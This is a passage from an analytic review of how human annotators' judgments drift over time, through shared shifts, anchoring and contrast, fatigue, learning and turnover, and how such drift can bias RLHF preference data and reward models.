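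Individual strictness seems fairly persistent over longer periods. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, studied 38,910 essays from Slovenia's school-leaving exam. Over five years, 221 teachers graded these essays, with two teachers grading each one. A teacher's estimated bias in one year correlated at 0.37 to 0.55 with the same teacher's bias in another, even though the essay topic changed every year. Differences between teachers explained 60% of the variation in these biases, and differences between years explained less than 1%.

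The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. To separate teachers' biases from essay quality, Zupanc and Štrumbelj required the biases of all teachers to sum to zero, and they fitted each year separately. If every teacher had become two points stricter in 2013, the change would have appeared in the model as worse essays. The average score stayed between 29.9 and 30.6 out of 50, which makes a large shared shift unlikely unless a change in essay quality offset it. Most of the earlier studies they review covered only three to seven days. Some found changes in strictness, one found that raters moved toward the average, and another found no drift.

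Mental health workers in Ontario use a standard scale to rate how badly a child's problems affect daily life. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012) asked trained workers to rate ten written cases at the start and again one and three years later, and compared the ratings with a criterion set by experts. For the main group of 315, the average correlation with the criterion for the total score was 0.990 at the start, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. The largest drop was on the scale for behavior toward others, where the correlation fell from 0.953 to 0.885 after one year but rose to 0.945 after three.

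Like the correlations between survey interviews, these would stay the same if every worker became stricter by the same amount. They would usually fall if the workers began to give weight to different symptoms, because some cases would then move up relative to others. So these results are better evidence for stable criteria than for stable strictness. They are also limited because only 193 of the 315 workers took part in the third year, and those who left may have been less consistent. The workers also knew that they were being tested, and written cases are easier to rate than real ones. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for case data.

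Examination researchers have looked less often for drift in criteria. Of the drift studies that Zupanc and Štrumbelj review, only one reports a change in how raters used the scoring rubric. But differences between raters in what they value are well established. In the Slovenian data, teachers who were strict about syntax also tended to be strict about style, but not about content. The kidney-allocation experiment by Keswani and colleagues is closer to a direct observation of changing criteria, since one group relied increasingly on a single feature over two weeks.

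### What cancels in a comparison

A rating compares an output with the annotator's own threshold, whereas a preference label compares two outputs with each other. To see why this matters, write the value of an output x to an annotator at time t as

u(x, t) = c(t) + w(t)·f(x)

Here f(x) lists the output's properties, such as accuracy and length, w(t) gives the weight of each, and c(t) is a constant that falls when the annotator becomes stricter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of choosing output a over output b is

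P(a preferred to b) = σ(u(a, t) − u(b, t)) = σ(w(t)·(f(a) − f(b)))

The constant c(t) appears in both values and cancels, but the weights do not.

In this example, two outputs differ only in length, with A at 4 units and B at 2. In March the annotator has c = 2 and a weight on length of 0.2. The table shows what happens if the annotator becomes half a point stricter, if the weight on length rises to 0.5, or if the weight rises to 0.5 and strictness rises by 0.9.

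| | Value of A | Value of B | Average | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 60% |
| Stricter by 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 60% |
| Weight on length 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 73% |
| Weight 0.5, stricter by 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 73% |

The added strictness lowers both ratings but does not change the choice. The average rating in the last row is the same as in March, so anyone tracking only this average would miss the considerable change in the annotator's preferences.

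The change in weight can also reverse which output usually wins. Suppose B is more accurate, by an amount worth 0.6 to the annotator. In March the gap in A's favor is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the annotator chooses A 45% of the time. With the higher weight on length, the gap is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the annotator chooses A 60% of the time.

If an annotator takes half a point off every answer, only the constant has changed. If the annotator takes more off for each unsupported claim, a weight has changed, and answers with many such claims will now lose comparisons they used to win. People often describe this second change as getting stricter too. If all the weights halve, the annotator loses discrimination. They still favor the same outputs, but less reliably, and the 60% in the March row becomes 55%.

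A reward model trained on the later choices will learn the new weights, and reinforcement learning can magnify them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the size of this effect for a chatbot that has reached the ideal balance between reward and the penalty for moving away from its starting point. If the reward gap between two responses grows by Δr, the odds of the chatbot producing the favored one are multiplied by exp(Δr / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the first example, the gap grows by 0.6. The chatbot's odds of giving the longer response rather than the shorter one would then be 3.3 times as high as under the March weights if λ = 0.5, and 20 times as high if λ = 0.2. Real training seldom reaches the ideal balance, so these figures are only a guide.

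Differences in strictness no longer cancel out when developers build pairs from ratings made on different dates. Suppose an annotator rates one output 3.8 in March. By June the annotator has become half a point stricter and gives 3.6 to another output that would have received 4.1 in March. Pairing these ratings makes the March output the winner, although the annotator would usually choose the June output if shown both together. The June outputs often come from a newer version of the chatbot. When they do, these errors all favor the old version, and the reward model may learn to penalize whatever is distinctive about the new one. Pairing ratings from two annotators who differ in strictness causes similar errors, but these roughly balance out if each annotator rates a random mix of outputs from both versions.

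The judgments annotators record alongside their choices can drift even when the choices don't. An annotator may become less willing to call a response "significantly better" while still picking the same winners. This matters for projects that use those ratings, for instance to discard weak preferences. Changes in strictness also affect any label that requires a threshold, such as whether a response is acceptable.

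### Why more annotators do not remove a shared shift

Projects commonly deal with unreliable judgments by averaging several of them. For the Slovenian exam, Zupanc and Štrumbelj estimate that half of all essays would get a score at least 3 points away from their true quality with one rater, at least 2 points with two, and at least 1.67 with three. Their simulation draws each rater's bias and random error independently, the condition under which averaging works best.

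If some of the error is common to all annotators, averaging cannot remove it. Write each annotator's error as a shared part plus an individual part, with the individual parts independent of each other and of the shared part. The average of n annotators then has

error variance = shared variance + individual variance / n

Suppose that, on a five-point scale, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the individual part has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Their variances are then 0.09 and 0.81.

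| Annotators | Shared variance | Individual variance / n | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 900 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.30 |

Adding eight annotators cuts the error by more than half. Adding another 891 reduces it by only 0.12 points more, and no number of annotators can bring it below 0.3.

The same holds for preference data when the shared change is in the weights. If every annotator's weight on length rises from 0.2 to 0.5, about 73% of them will choose the longer output in the first example, however many people the project employs. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that 73% more precise. The overall preference can also shift when only some of the labels are affected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if annotators make 20% of the labels in a state that raises their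 chance of preferring a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, however large the dataset. They have in mind annotators strained by distressing material, who might come to favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, and they have no direct evidence that it has happened in RLHF.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate how much information is lost when annotators' errors are correlated. A group of n annotators whose errors have a correlation of ρ is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent annotators. With ρ = 0.1, a group of 200 is as informative as fewer than ten independent annotators, and a workforce of 1,000 split into five such groups is as informative as about 48. The errors of the annotators in the table above also have a correlation of 0.1, since their shared variance is 0.09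 out of a total of 0.90. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

The examination data suggest that the drift that raters share can be small, at least when they grade a fixed set of essays or answers from one round of tests. RLHF annotators have more reason to drift together, because they all see the same chatbot's outputs change.

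## Anchoring and contrast with the items just seen

An annotator's judgment of an answer can depend on the answer just before it. This sequence effect acts within seconds, so it isn't drift, but it can lead a whole group of annotators to make the same error if they all see the items in the same order. It can also look like drift when the mix of items changes.

Psychologists have proposed three main mechanisms. Suppose an annotator has just given an excellent answer a 5 and now reads an average one that deserves a 3.

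- **Anchoring**, or assimilation: the annotator starts from the last score and adjusts too little, so the average answer gets more than a 3. Neighboring scores become more alike, which produces a positive correlation.
- **Contrast**: the average answer looks worse after the excellent one and gets less than a 3. The correlation is negative.
- **The gambler's fallacy**: the annotator expects good and bad answers to alternate, and so leans toward a low score before reading. This correlation is also negative.

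In each case, the correlation is measured after allowing for the quality of the items. Its sign can't distinguish contrast from the gambler's fallacy. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found negative correlations, unrelated to the merits of the cases, in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The effect was stronger after longer runs of the same decision and among less experienced people. The researchers favor the gambler's fallacy as the explanation but could not completely rule out contrast.

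Anchoring and contrast can also occur together. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) analyzed how 25 students rated the attractiveness of 80 faces, twice each, on a scale from 1 to 8. Each face had a baseline value from a separate group's ratings. On average, a student's rating rose by 0.21 for each extra point they had given the previous face (anchoring) and fell by 0.23 for each extra point of that face's baseline value (contrast). Students also rated a face about 1.09 points higher for each extra point of its own baseline value, so the two effects nearly canceled (0.21 × 1.09 − 0.23 ≈ 0), and an analysis of the previous face's baseline value alone would have found almost no effect.

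In a later experiment, Huang and colleagues alternated faces with ringtones. The contrast with the previous item disappeared, but the anchoring on the previous rating remained. They concluded that contrast comes from perception and anchoring from the act of giving a rating.

### Sequence effects in crowdsourced labels

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing datasets of crowdsourced labels. They predicted each label from the same worker's previous label while holding the true value fixed:

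label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × true value + random error

If workers judge each item on its own, β₁ is zero. Anchoring makes it positive, and contrast or the gambler's fallacy makes it negative. The formula leaves out the previous item's quality, so when several mechanisms operate together, β₁ measures only their net effect.

Two of the datasets had yes-or-no labels, with experts' labels as the true values. In one, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another (textual entailment), and in the other, which of two events came first. After Mathur and colleagues removed workers who had given every item the same label, β₁ was −0.19 for entailment and −0.51 for event order, in log-odds. An item with a 50% chance of being labeled "true" after a "false" label would therefore have a 45% chance after a "true" label in the entailment task and a 37% chance in the event-order task.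 Workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time showed similar effects (−0.17 and −0.57).

The result for event order depends on removing the uniform labelers. When they are included, the coefficient is not statistically significant in either dataset, and the published table gives a value of +0.20 that the text describes as negative.

Workers' ratings of translations correlated positively with the ratings they had given just before. The workers used a 100-point slider to judge how well each translation preserved the original's meaning, in sets of 100 items with at least 15 workers per set. Mathur and colleagues standardized the scores, so β₁ is how many standard deviations higher a score was when the previous score was one standard deviation higher. It was 0.030 for good workers and 0.192 for those whom the project had rejected for poor quality. For a good worker whose scores have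 a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.030 standard deviations is less than one point.

Among good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of the set to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were still learning to use the scale at the beginning. Rejected workers did not improve in this way.

The small coefficients for translation probably understate the effect. The "true value" of each translation was the average score from at least 15 good workers, who had all seen the items in the same order. If a strong translation raised everyone's score for the next one, that average included the increase, and the regression would attribute it to the second translation's quality.

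A direct comparison gives a larger effect. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scored item than after a low-scored one. The gap was still 0.12 when Mathur and colleagues averaged scores from 15 workers. Some of it may be chance, because the items were in one fixed order and better translations could have happened to follow other good ones.

Slow drift can produce a positive β₁ without any anchoring. If an annotator becomes more lenient over a campaign, late scores will be high for their items and early ones low, so neighboring scores will resemble each other. In the translation data, controlling for an item's position in the set made no difference. Over a longer campaign, analysts could compare scores further apart to distinguish drift from anchoring. With a coefficient of 0.030, the influence of one score falls to less than 0.1% of its original size after two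 items, whereas drift would still link scores dozens of items apart.

### Changes over a batch of 50

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested whether labels change with an item's position in a batch. They used a dataset in which 908 annotators labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely to be called hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be called offensive.

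Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may have caused the decline, but they say the cause is unclear. The decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of five screen layouts and two kinds of label. Each batch was in random order, but all 15 of its annotators saw the same order, so it is impossible to test for contrast or anchoring, or to separate the effect of a tweet's position from that of its content. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the decline could even come from a failure of the randomization.

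Their standard errors also look too small. They match those expected from 44,550 independent labels, but each tweet received about 15 of those labels, always at the same position. If two labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline for offensive language would still be significant, but the one for hate speech would not.

The layout of the task had a larger effect than position. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), who collected the data, report in *Annotation Sensitivity* that annotators found hate speech in 26.8% of tweets when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen. They found it in 33.5% when they labeled the whole batch for hate speech first and then went through it again for offensive language.

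In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), each in a separate random order. Two of them rated 250 of the texts again four months later and then gave interviews. One thought that, after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This sounds like contrast, though looking for a change after a run also fits the gambler's fallacy. Gailit and colleagues suggest that such effects may explain some of the disagreement between annotators, but they did not test this in the scores.

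### Evidence from judgments of model outputs

Very few experiments since 2025 have tested sequence effects in people's judgments of model outputs, and none appears to have asked people to compare pairs of chatbot responses. Existing preference data are of limited help because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, they usually don't record what an annotator saw earlier.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiments, with 713 participants in total. People saw blurred photos with a box that an image model had supposedly drawn around a face, and they confirmed the box or moved it. In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed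 constant for a third. The order had a small effect on how closely people's boxes matched the model's.

In the second experiment, where participants did two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between, the order had no detectable effect on agreement with the model. Its effects on accuracy were small and inconsistent in both experiments. This is mildly reassuring for RLHF, where annotators also switch to a new model between batches. But a face has a correct location, and people may be easier to influence when they are deciding which of two answers they prefer.

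*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* includes a smaller test of whether annotators became more irritable after a passage that rejected a position no competent author would hold, as the researchers suspected they might. In the five passages after each of the six blatant cases, the two annotators chose "annoying" 9% and 5% of the time, compared with 11% and 9% elsewhere. With so few cases, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

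AI judges show sequence effects too. In Li and Ding's *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three small models accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. The other two models showed the same tendency.

*AMEL* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which a run of approvals seems to encourage more approvals. But in its fixed-order test, the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, so their quality could explain the result. Neither experiment is evidence about people, but the effects matter when a project mixes human and AI labels.

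### What a random order can fix

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a separate random order. If every annotator sees an average answer straight after the best one in the batch, contrast lowers everyone's score for the average answer, and adding annotators does not correct this. With separate orders, the same answer follows a good one for some annotators and a bad one for others. The sequence effect then becomes part of each annotator's individual error, whose influence on the combined score shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

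The single-worker scores in the translation data imply a typical shift of about 0.07 standard deviations, depending on whether the previous item was low, middling or high. If each worker saw the items in a different order, averaging 15 workers' scores would reduce this to about 0.02. Some projects already use separate orders, including the human evaluation in *DARC* (2026), which had five annotators per item and shuffled the items separately for each annotator.

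A single random order shared by everyone lacks this benefit, as the translation and tweet datasets illustrate. Researchers can also balance the orders deliberately. In a Williams design, each item appears equally often in every position and directly after every other item. In Li and Ding's simulations with six items, this design raised the chance of identifying the best one by 1 to 3 percentage points for one simulated judge and made no clear difference for another.

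Individual labels stay noisy even when annotators see items in separate orders. A project that collects only one label per comparison can't average out the noise for that item, though errors can still balance out across many similar items. Sequence effects can also make annotators look less consistent with themselves. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* proposes testing for this by having people rate the same items twice, either in the same order or in a different one. If their ratings change more when the order differs, the order is influencing them.

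The noise can also weaken preferences. Suppose an annotator would normally choose output A 90% of the time, but the preceding item shifts the log-odds up by 1 half the time and down by 1 the other half. The probability of choosing A is then either 96% or 77%, for an average of 86%. A reward model trained on these choices would still favor A, but by less than it should.

For comparisons, the software should also shuffle which output appears on the left. An annotator who tends to repeat the last choice, or to alternate, will then favor a side of the screen without favoring any particular kind of response. But some orders cannot be shuffled. In Bai and colleagues' task, the conversation continued after each choice, so annotators had to judge the second turn after the first.

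Random ordering also fails when the whole batch changes. If every answer in June comes from a new and better chatbot, each will appear among that chatbot's other answers, whatever the order. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how much such a change can affect ratings. They started with 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems, that listeners had rated together on a five-point scale. New listeners then heard only the top half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth.

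One system scored 1.28 points lower when listeners heard it only among the top 11 systems. Cooper and Yamagishi had selected systems with high original scores, so some decline was likely by chance. But each original score came from about 300 ratings, so chance could explain only a small part of the drop. The new listeners were not the ones who gave the original scores, so the drop was an effect of context and did not require anyone to change their standards over time.

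The weaker systems in each group lost the most, while some of the best gained slightly, because listeners were spreading the remaining systems over more of the scale. A uniform drop in ratings would cancel out in a comparison between two outputs, but wider gaps would not. If annotators stretch their judgments in the same way, this could also affect preference data. To prevent this, a project would have to keep the range of quality similar from batch to batch, for instance by mixing in outputs from earlier versions.

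## Fatigue, learning and turnover over weeks of labeling

Shuffling the items can cancel the influence of one item on the next, but not changes that build up over weeks. Professional annotators get tired and bored, learn the task, and sometimes quit. Fatigue should make labels worse and learning should make them better, while turnover can shift the average even if no annotator's judgment changes. Results over longer periods vary. One very large project found almost no change over months, but agreement collapsed within ten weeks in a small one.

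### Nine million annotations with little decline

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of images, a task that ran for nine months. Others wrote questions and answers about images or checked whether such pairs were correct, tasks that ran for three months each. The busiest 1% of the describers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

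Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell slightly, from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. The researchers had expected obvious signs of fatigue. Checkers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. Individuals changed more, by about three percentage points on average, but some improved while others got worse.

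Some changes did not show up in accuracy. Checkers' time per pair fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Writers became more repetitive, and the share of distinct two-word sequences in their questions fell from 60.7% to 54.0%. About 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers settled into stock phrases that fit almost any image, but their work still counted as correct.

Differences in accuracy between question writers lasted. Hata and colleagues could use a writer's first five tasks, about 70 questions, to predict that person's accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points. Guessing the overall average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points.

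An item counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it, so accuracy would have looked stable even if all the checkers had grown more lenient together. To test the checking, the researchers gave 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority verdict matched the old one 99.3% of the time. Many of those matches would be expected by chance, because most items were correct. If 97% of them were, two unrelated sets of verdicts would match about 94% of the time. Still, at most 0.7% of the verdicts changed, so any shared shift in the checkers' standards on this task was probably small.

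The researchers measured time as a percentage of each person's total tasks. For example, the halfway point is task 100 for someone who did 200 tasks and task 200 for someone who did 400. Every worker counts at every point on the curve, so the average can't rise just because weak workers left. But a change that affected everybody in the same week would be spread across the whole curve and hard to see. Someone who quit as soon as their work began to slip would also show very little decline.

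In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 workers check image descriptions and required them to get either 96% or 70% of the gold items right. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so workers did not reduce their effort to the minimum. But of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped once they fell below the threshold. Steady accuracy among people who can quit at any time is weaker evidence about annotators on a fixed contract, who may have to keep working when tired.

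### Fatigue within a day

An average over hundreds of people can hide a few who got much worse. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked for such people among 2,571 crowd workers who each labeled 200 small pictures of animals and vehicles. They found 18, less than 1% of the workforce, whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first 100 pictures to the second. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. If every worker had been right 95% of the time throughout, chance would have produced only one or two declines that large, so most of the 18 declines are probably real.

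The declines took different forms. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another worker's accuracy dropped to around 15% for a short stretch and then recovered completely. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures didn't cause the declines. These look like lapses of attention, which add errors to the data but don't change the standard a worker applies.

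Professionals can tire within hours too. Mou and colleagues cite an experiment in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. They also cite an analysis of 117,402 reports in which trainee radiologists' drafts differed more from the final, supervised versions as the day went on, though the gap narrowed somewhat around lunch.

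Fatigue that disappears after a break or a night's sleep is not drift over a campaign. It can look like drift if working hours change, for example if annotators label in the morning in March and late at night in June. Fatigue may not have caused the decline that Beck and colleagues found over batches of 50 tweets, but if it did, the decline would also restart with every batch.

*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) studied crowd workers who wrote reading-comprehension questions, and tracked signs of low effort such as copying from the text or spending little time on it. It examined whether fatigue or the difficulty of the text explained these shortcuts, and found no simple predictor. However, each worker did at most 32 texts, a short job compared with weeks of labeling. Differences between workers did matter, as those who took more shortcuts also tended to do worse on puzzles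 with a tempting wrong answer.

### Three students and a falling kappa

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports the clearest decline in agreement. Three native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets between mid-March and late May. All three were students. After a short training phase, they labeled seven batches of 500. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth.

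The researchers used a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, so the coefficient does not fall merely because one label becomes rare. With this project's five labels, the coefficients correspond to a pair of annotators agreeing on about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The researchers tested several explanations for the decline.

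One was that the students had gone on "autopilot" and were repeating the same label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If tweets arrive in random order and p is the share of each label, then

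average run length ≈ 1 / (1 − sum of p²).

The finished dataset is about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.56 identical labels. A mix of 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive would raise the average to 1.77 with no loss of attention. The mix could change because the tweets changed, or because an annotator moved the line between neutral and negative, by far the most common point of disagreement. One could shuffle each annotator's labels within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones, to distinguish a changed mix from inattentive repetition.

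Faster labeling did not explain the decline in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came between the first two batches, when agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. Agreement did not depend much on a tweet's length, or on whether software had confidently recognized it as Setswana.

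The strongest pattern involved how far apart in time the three students had labeled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers conclude that the time between labels of the same tweet is the main predictor of agreement, and recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours. That may well be good advice, but the table is weak evidence that the delay caused the disagreement, because the gaps grew over the campaign, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. The last four batches contain about 2,000 tweets with an average kappa of roughly 0.67, very close to the size and kappa of the group labeled more than a day apart.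 If these are largely the same tweets, anything else that lowered agreement in April and May would produce the same table.

Academic pressure is one possible cause of the lower agreement. The fifth batch coincided with the end of a university quarter, when many tests and assignments were due, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. The researchers use the calendar to explain why the students' schedules diverged. But students with exams coming up may also have labeled carelessly, in which case the long gaps would be a side effect rather than the cause. Anyone could test this with the released timestamps by checking whether, within one batch, tweets labeled close together in time still show better agreement.

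The three students labeled 901 tweets within a minute of one another. At ten or twenty seconds per tweet, they could do this so often only by working through the batch in step. They may have sat in the same room and discussed the difficult cases, although the software hid their labels from one another. Timing alone is unlikely to explain why they agreed almost perfectly on ambiguous tweets. If they did confer, the early kappas were too high, and part of the decline reflects disagreement that would have been present from the start had they worked independently.

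The study therefore can't show how much any of the three drifted. A purely shared drift is an unlikely explanation, though, since it would have left their agreement intact. The researchers also mention *NaijaSenti*, an earlier sentiment dataset in Nigerian languages, where agreement declined across batches in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá for reasons nobody investigated.

### What people learn by labeling

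Relabeling the same items is a more direct way to look for change. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* did this with 25 people, 10 of them experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and the other 15 teenagers, parents and teachers. They read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, that person used. Each annotator labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 more over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch.

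On average, annotators kept about 65% of their original technique labels. Ordinary inconsistency could explain many of the changes, especially since the task allowed several labels per dialogue, so the direction of the changes is more informative. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators used "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more often. The most common substitution was from "liking" to "labeling", with 15 cases.

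The researchers think annotators had replaced vague impressions with more precise categories. This is plausible, but the evidence for improvement is indirect because the dialogues have no correct labels to check against. Inter-annotator agreement (alpha) rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. The overall rise, from 0.319 to 0.327, was not statistically significant. Experts also listed more possible consequences of giving in, 3.27 per dialogue instead of 2.28. Annotators in every group became more certain of their answers, but not necessarily more accurate.

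The researchers also tested the labels by using them to teach language models. They gave a model 30 labeled dialogues as examples and measured how closely its labels for the main set matched the annotators' labels, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same techniques. The average was 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the late ones. Fine-tuning a smaller model on each set of labels produced an even smaller gain, from 0.268 to 0.275.

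These gains don't establish that the later labels were better, because the test set consisted of the annotators' own labels from the middle of the campaign. If everyone had picked up the same misunderstanding in the first days of the main round, a model trained on the late labels would also have scored higher. The organizers had also held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues. They avoided discussing particular dialogues, but the session may still have changed how annotators understood the categories, and it came after the early labels but before both the test labels and the late ones.

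Annotators may have been tiring while they learned. In the repeat round, they took less time per dialogue, 5.9 minutes instead of 6.6. But their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6, and they rated their own performance lower. The researchers interpret this as a stage of learning when people start to notice their mistakes, but four weeks of demanding work could also explain the higher workload scores and lower self-ratings.

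Improvement is much easier to establish when a judgment can be checked against external evidence, which isn't possible for a preference between a brisk answer and a friendly one. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, trained annotators to decide whether a source document supports a machine-written sentence. If an annotator answers such a question differently after a month, anyone can check the document to see which answer was right.

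### Why the long-run results differ

The three long projects measured different things.

| | Image tasks | Setswana tweets | Influence techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Hundreds, each with at least 100 tasks | 3 | 25 |
| Duration | 3 to 9 months | About 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Comparison | Workers with the majority verdict | Annotators with one another | Annotators with their own earlier labels |
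| Result | Accuracy changed by about 1 point | Kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 | People kept about 65% of their labels |

Agreement between annotators can fall while their accuracy stays the same. Suppose that two annotators each label 90% of a set of yes-or-no items correctly. They agree on every item if they get the same ones wrong, but on only 80% of items if their mistakes don't overlap.

The tasks also left different amounts of room for change. An attentive worker will give the same answer in any month when asked whether a picture shows a zebra with stripes, because the answer is not a matter of opinion. Labeling a sarcastic tweet about a politician as negative or neutral depends on the reader's threshold for negativity, which can change over time. Comparing two good chatbot answers is more like labeling the tweets.

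Group size also matters, because one distracted student among three annotators lowers agreement in two of the three pairs but would barely affect the average among hundreds of crowd workers. The crowd workers could also stop as soon as the work became tedious, whereas the three students had batches to finish. Two of the students completed their last batch the day before the university suspended non-academic activities.

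The results from image tasks suggest that RLHF annotators will keep working carefully. They are weaker evidence that annotators' preferences will stay stable, because a worker can remain careful for months while slowly coming to like a different kind of answer.

### When the workforce changes

Departures alone can produce a trend in the labels. If six of a team's ten annotators are right 95% of the time and the other four 80%, the team's average is 89%. If three of the weaker ones leave, the average rises to about 93% without anyone improving, and the rise can be mistaken for learning.

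In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, agreement within the team fell sharply in a round when a newcomer joined two returning annotators. The returning annotators agreed with each other on 69.3% of the texts, almost the same as the 68.3% of the round before. The newcomer found stigma more than twice as often as either of them and agreed with them on only 54.0% and 55.3% of the texts, hardly better than chance. The drop in the team's overall agreement could easily be mistaken for the loss of a common standard.

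The newcomer, a doctoral student, replaced a psychology professor who had agreed with one of the returning annotators on 85% of the texts, so the team also lost its most consistent pair. The organizers had also introduced a new rule for that round to separate texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it. The returning pair's agreement hardly changed under the new rule, which suggests that the newcomer was the main cause. But the data can't rule out that the newcomer would have agreed more with the others under the old rule.

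Turnover can also hide drift. Suppose every annotator becomes 0.1 points stricter each month and leaves after six months. Once hiring is steady, the team keeps the same mix of new and experienced people, so its average strictness stays flat even though every member drifts. To detect the drift, a project has to track each person separately and record how long they have been working. Even then, the people who stay long enough to track may differ from those who leave, as in the experiment where workers quit after falling below the required accuracy.

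### Distress as a shared cause

Ordinary tiredness and practice seem to shift different annotators' judgments in different directions, which limits the damage to a reward model. In their rater-state hypothesis, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained distress changes what annotators prefer, and that people who work under the same conditions will change in similar ways. Distress could therefore shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction.

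The distress could affect preference data in two ways. Annotators who spend part of their week labeling violent or abusive material for a safety filter might still feel the strain when they compare chatbot answers, in which case their choices should depend on their earlier assignments. The comparisons themselves could also be distressing, because some prompts are about suicide or abuse. In that case, choices should shift within a session as annotators see more of these prompts.

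According to the hypothesis, distressed annotators come to favor answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and wait a long time before turning to advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this style "survival level emotional authenticity" and make five predictions:

- The more distressing content annotators have seen in total, the more they prefer answers in this style.
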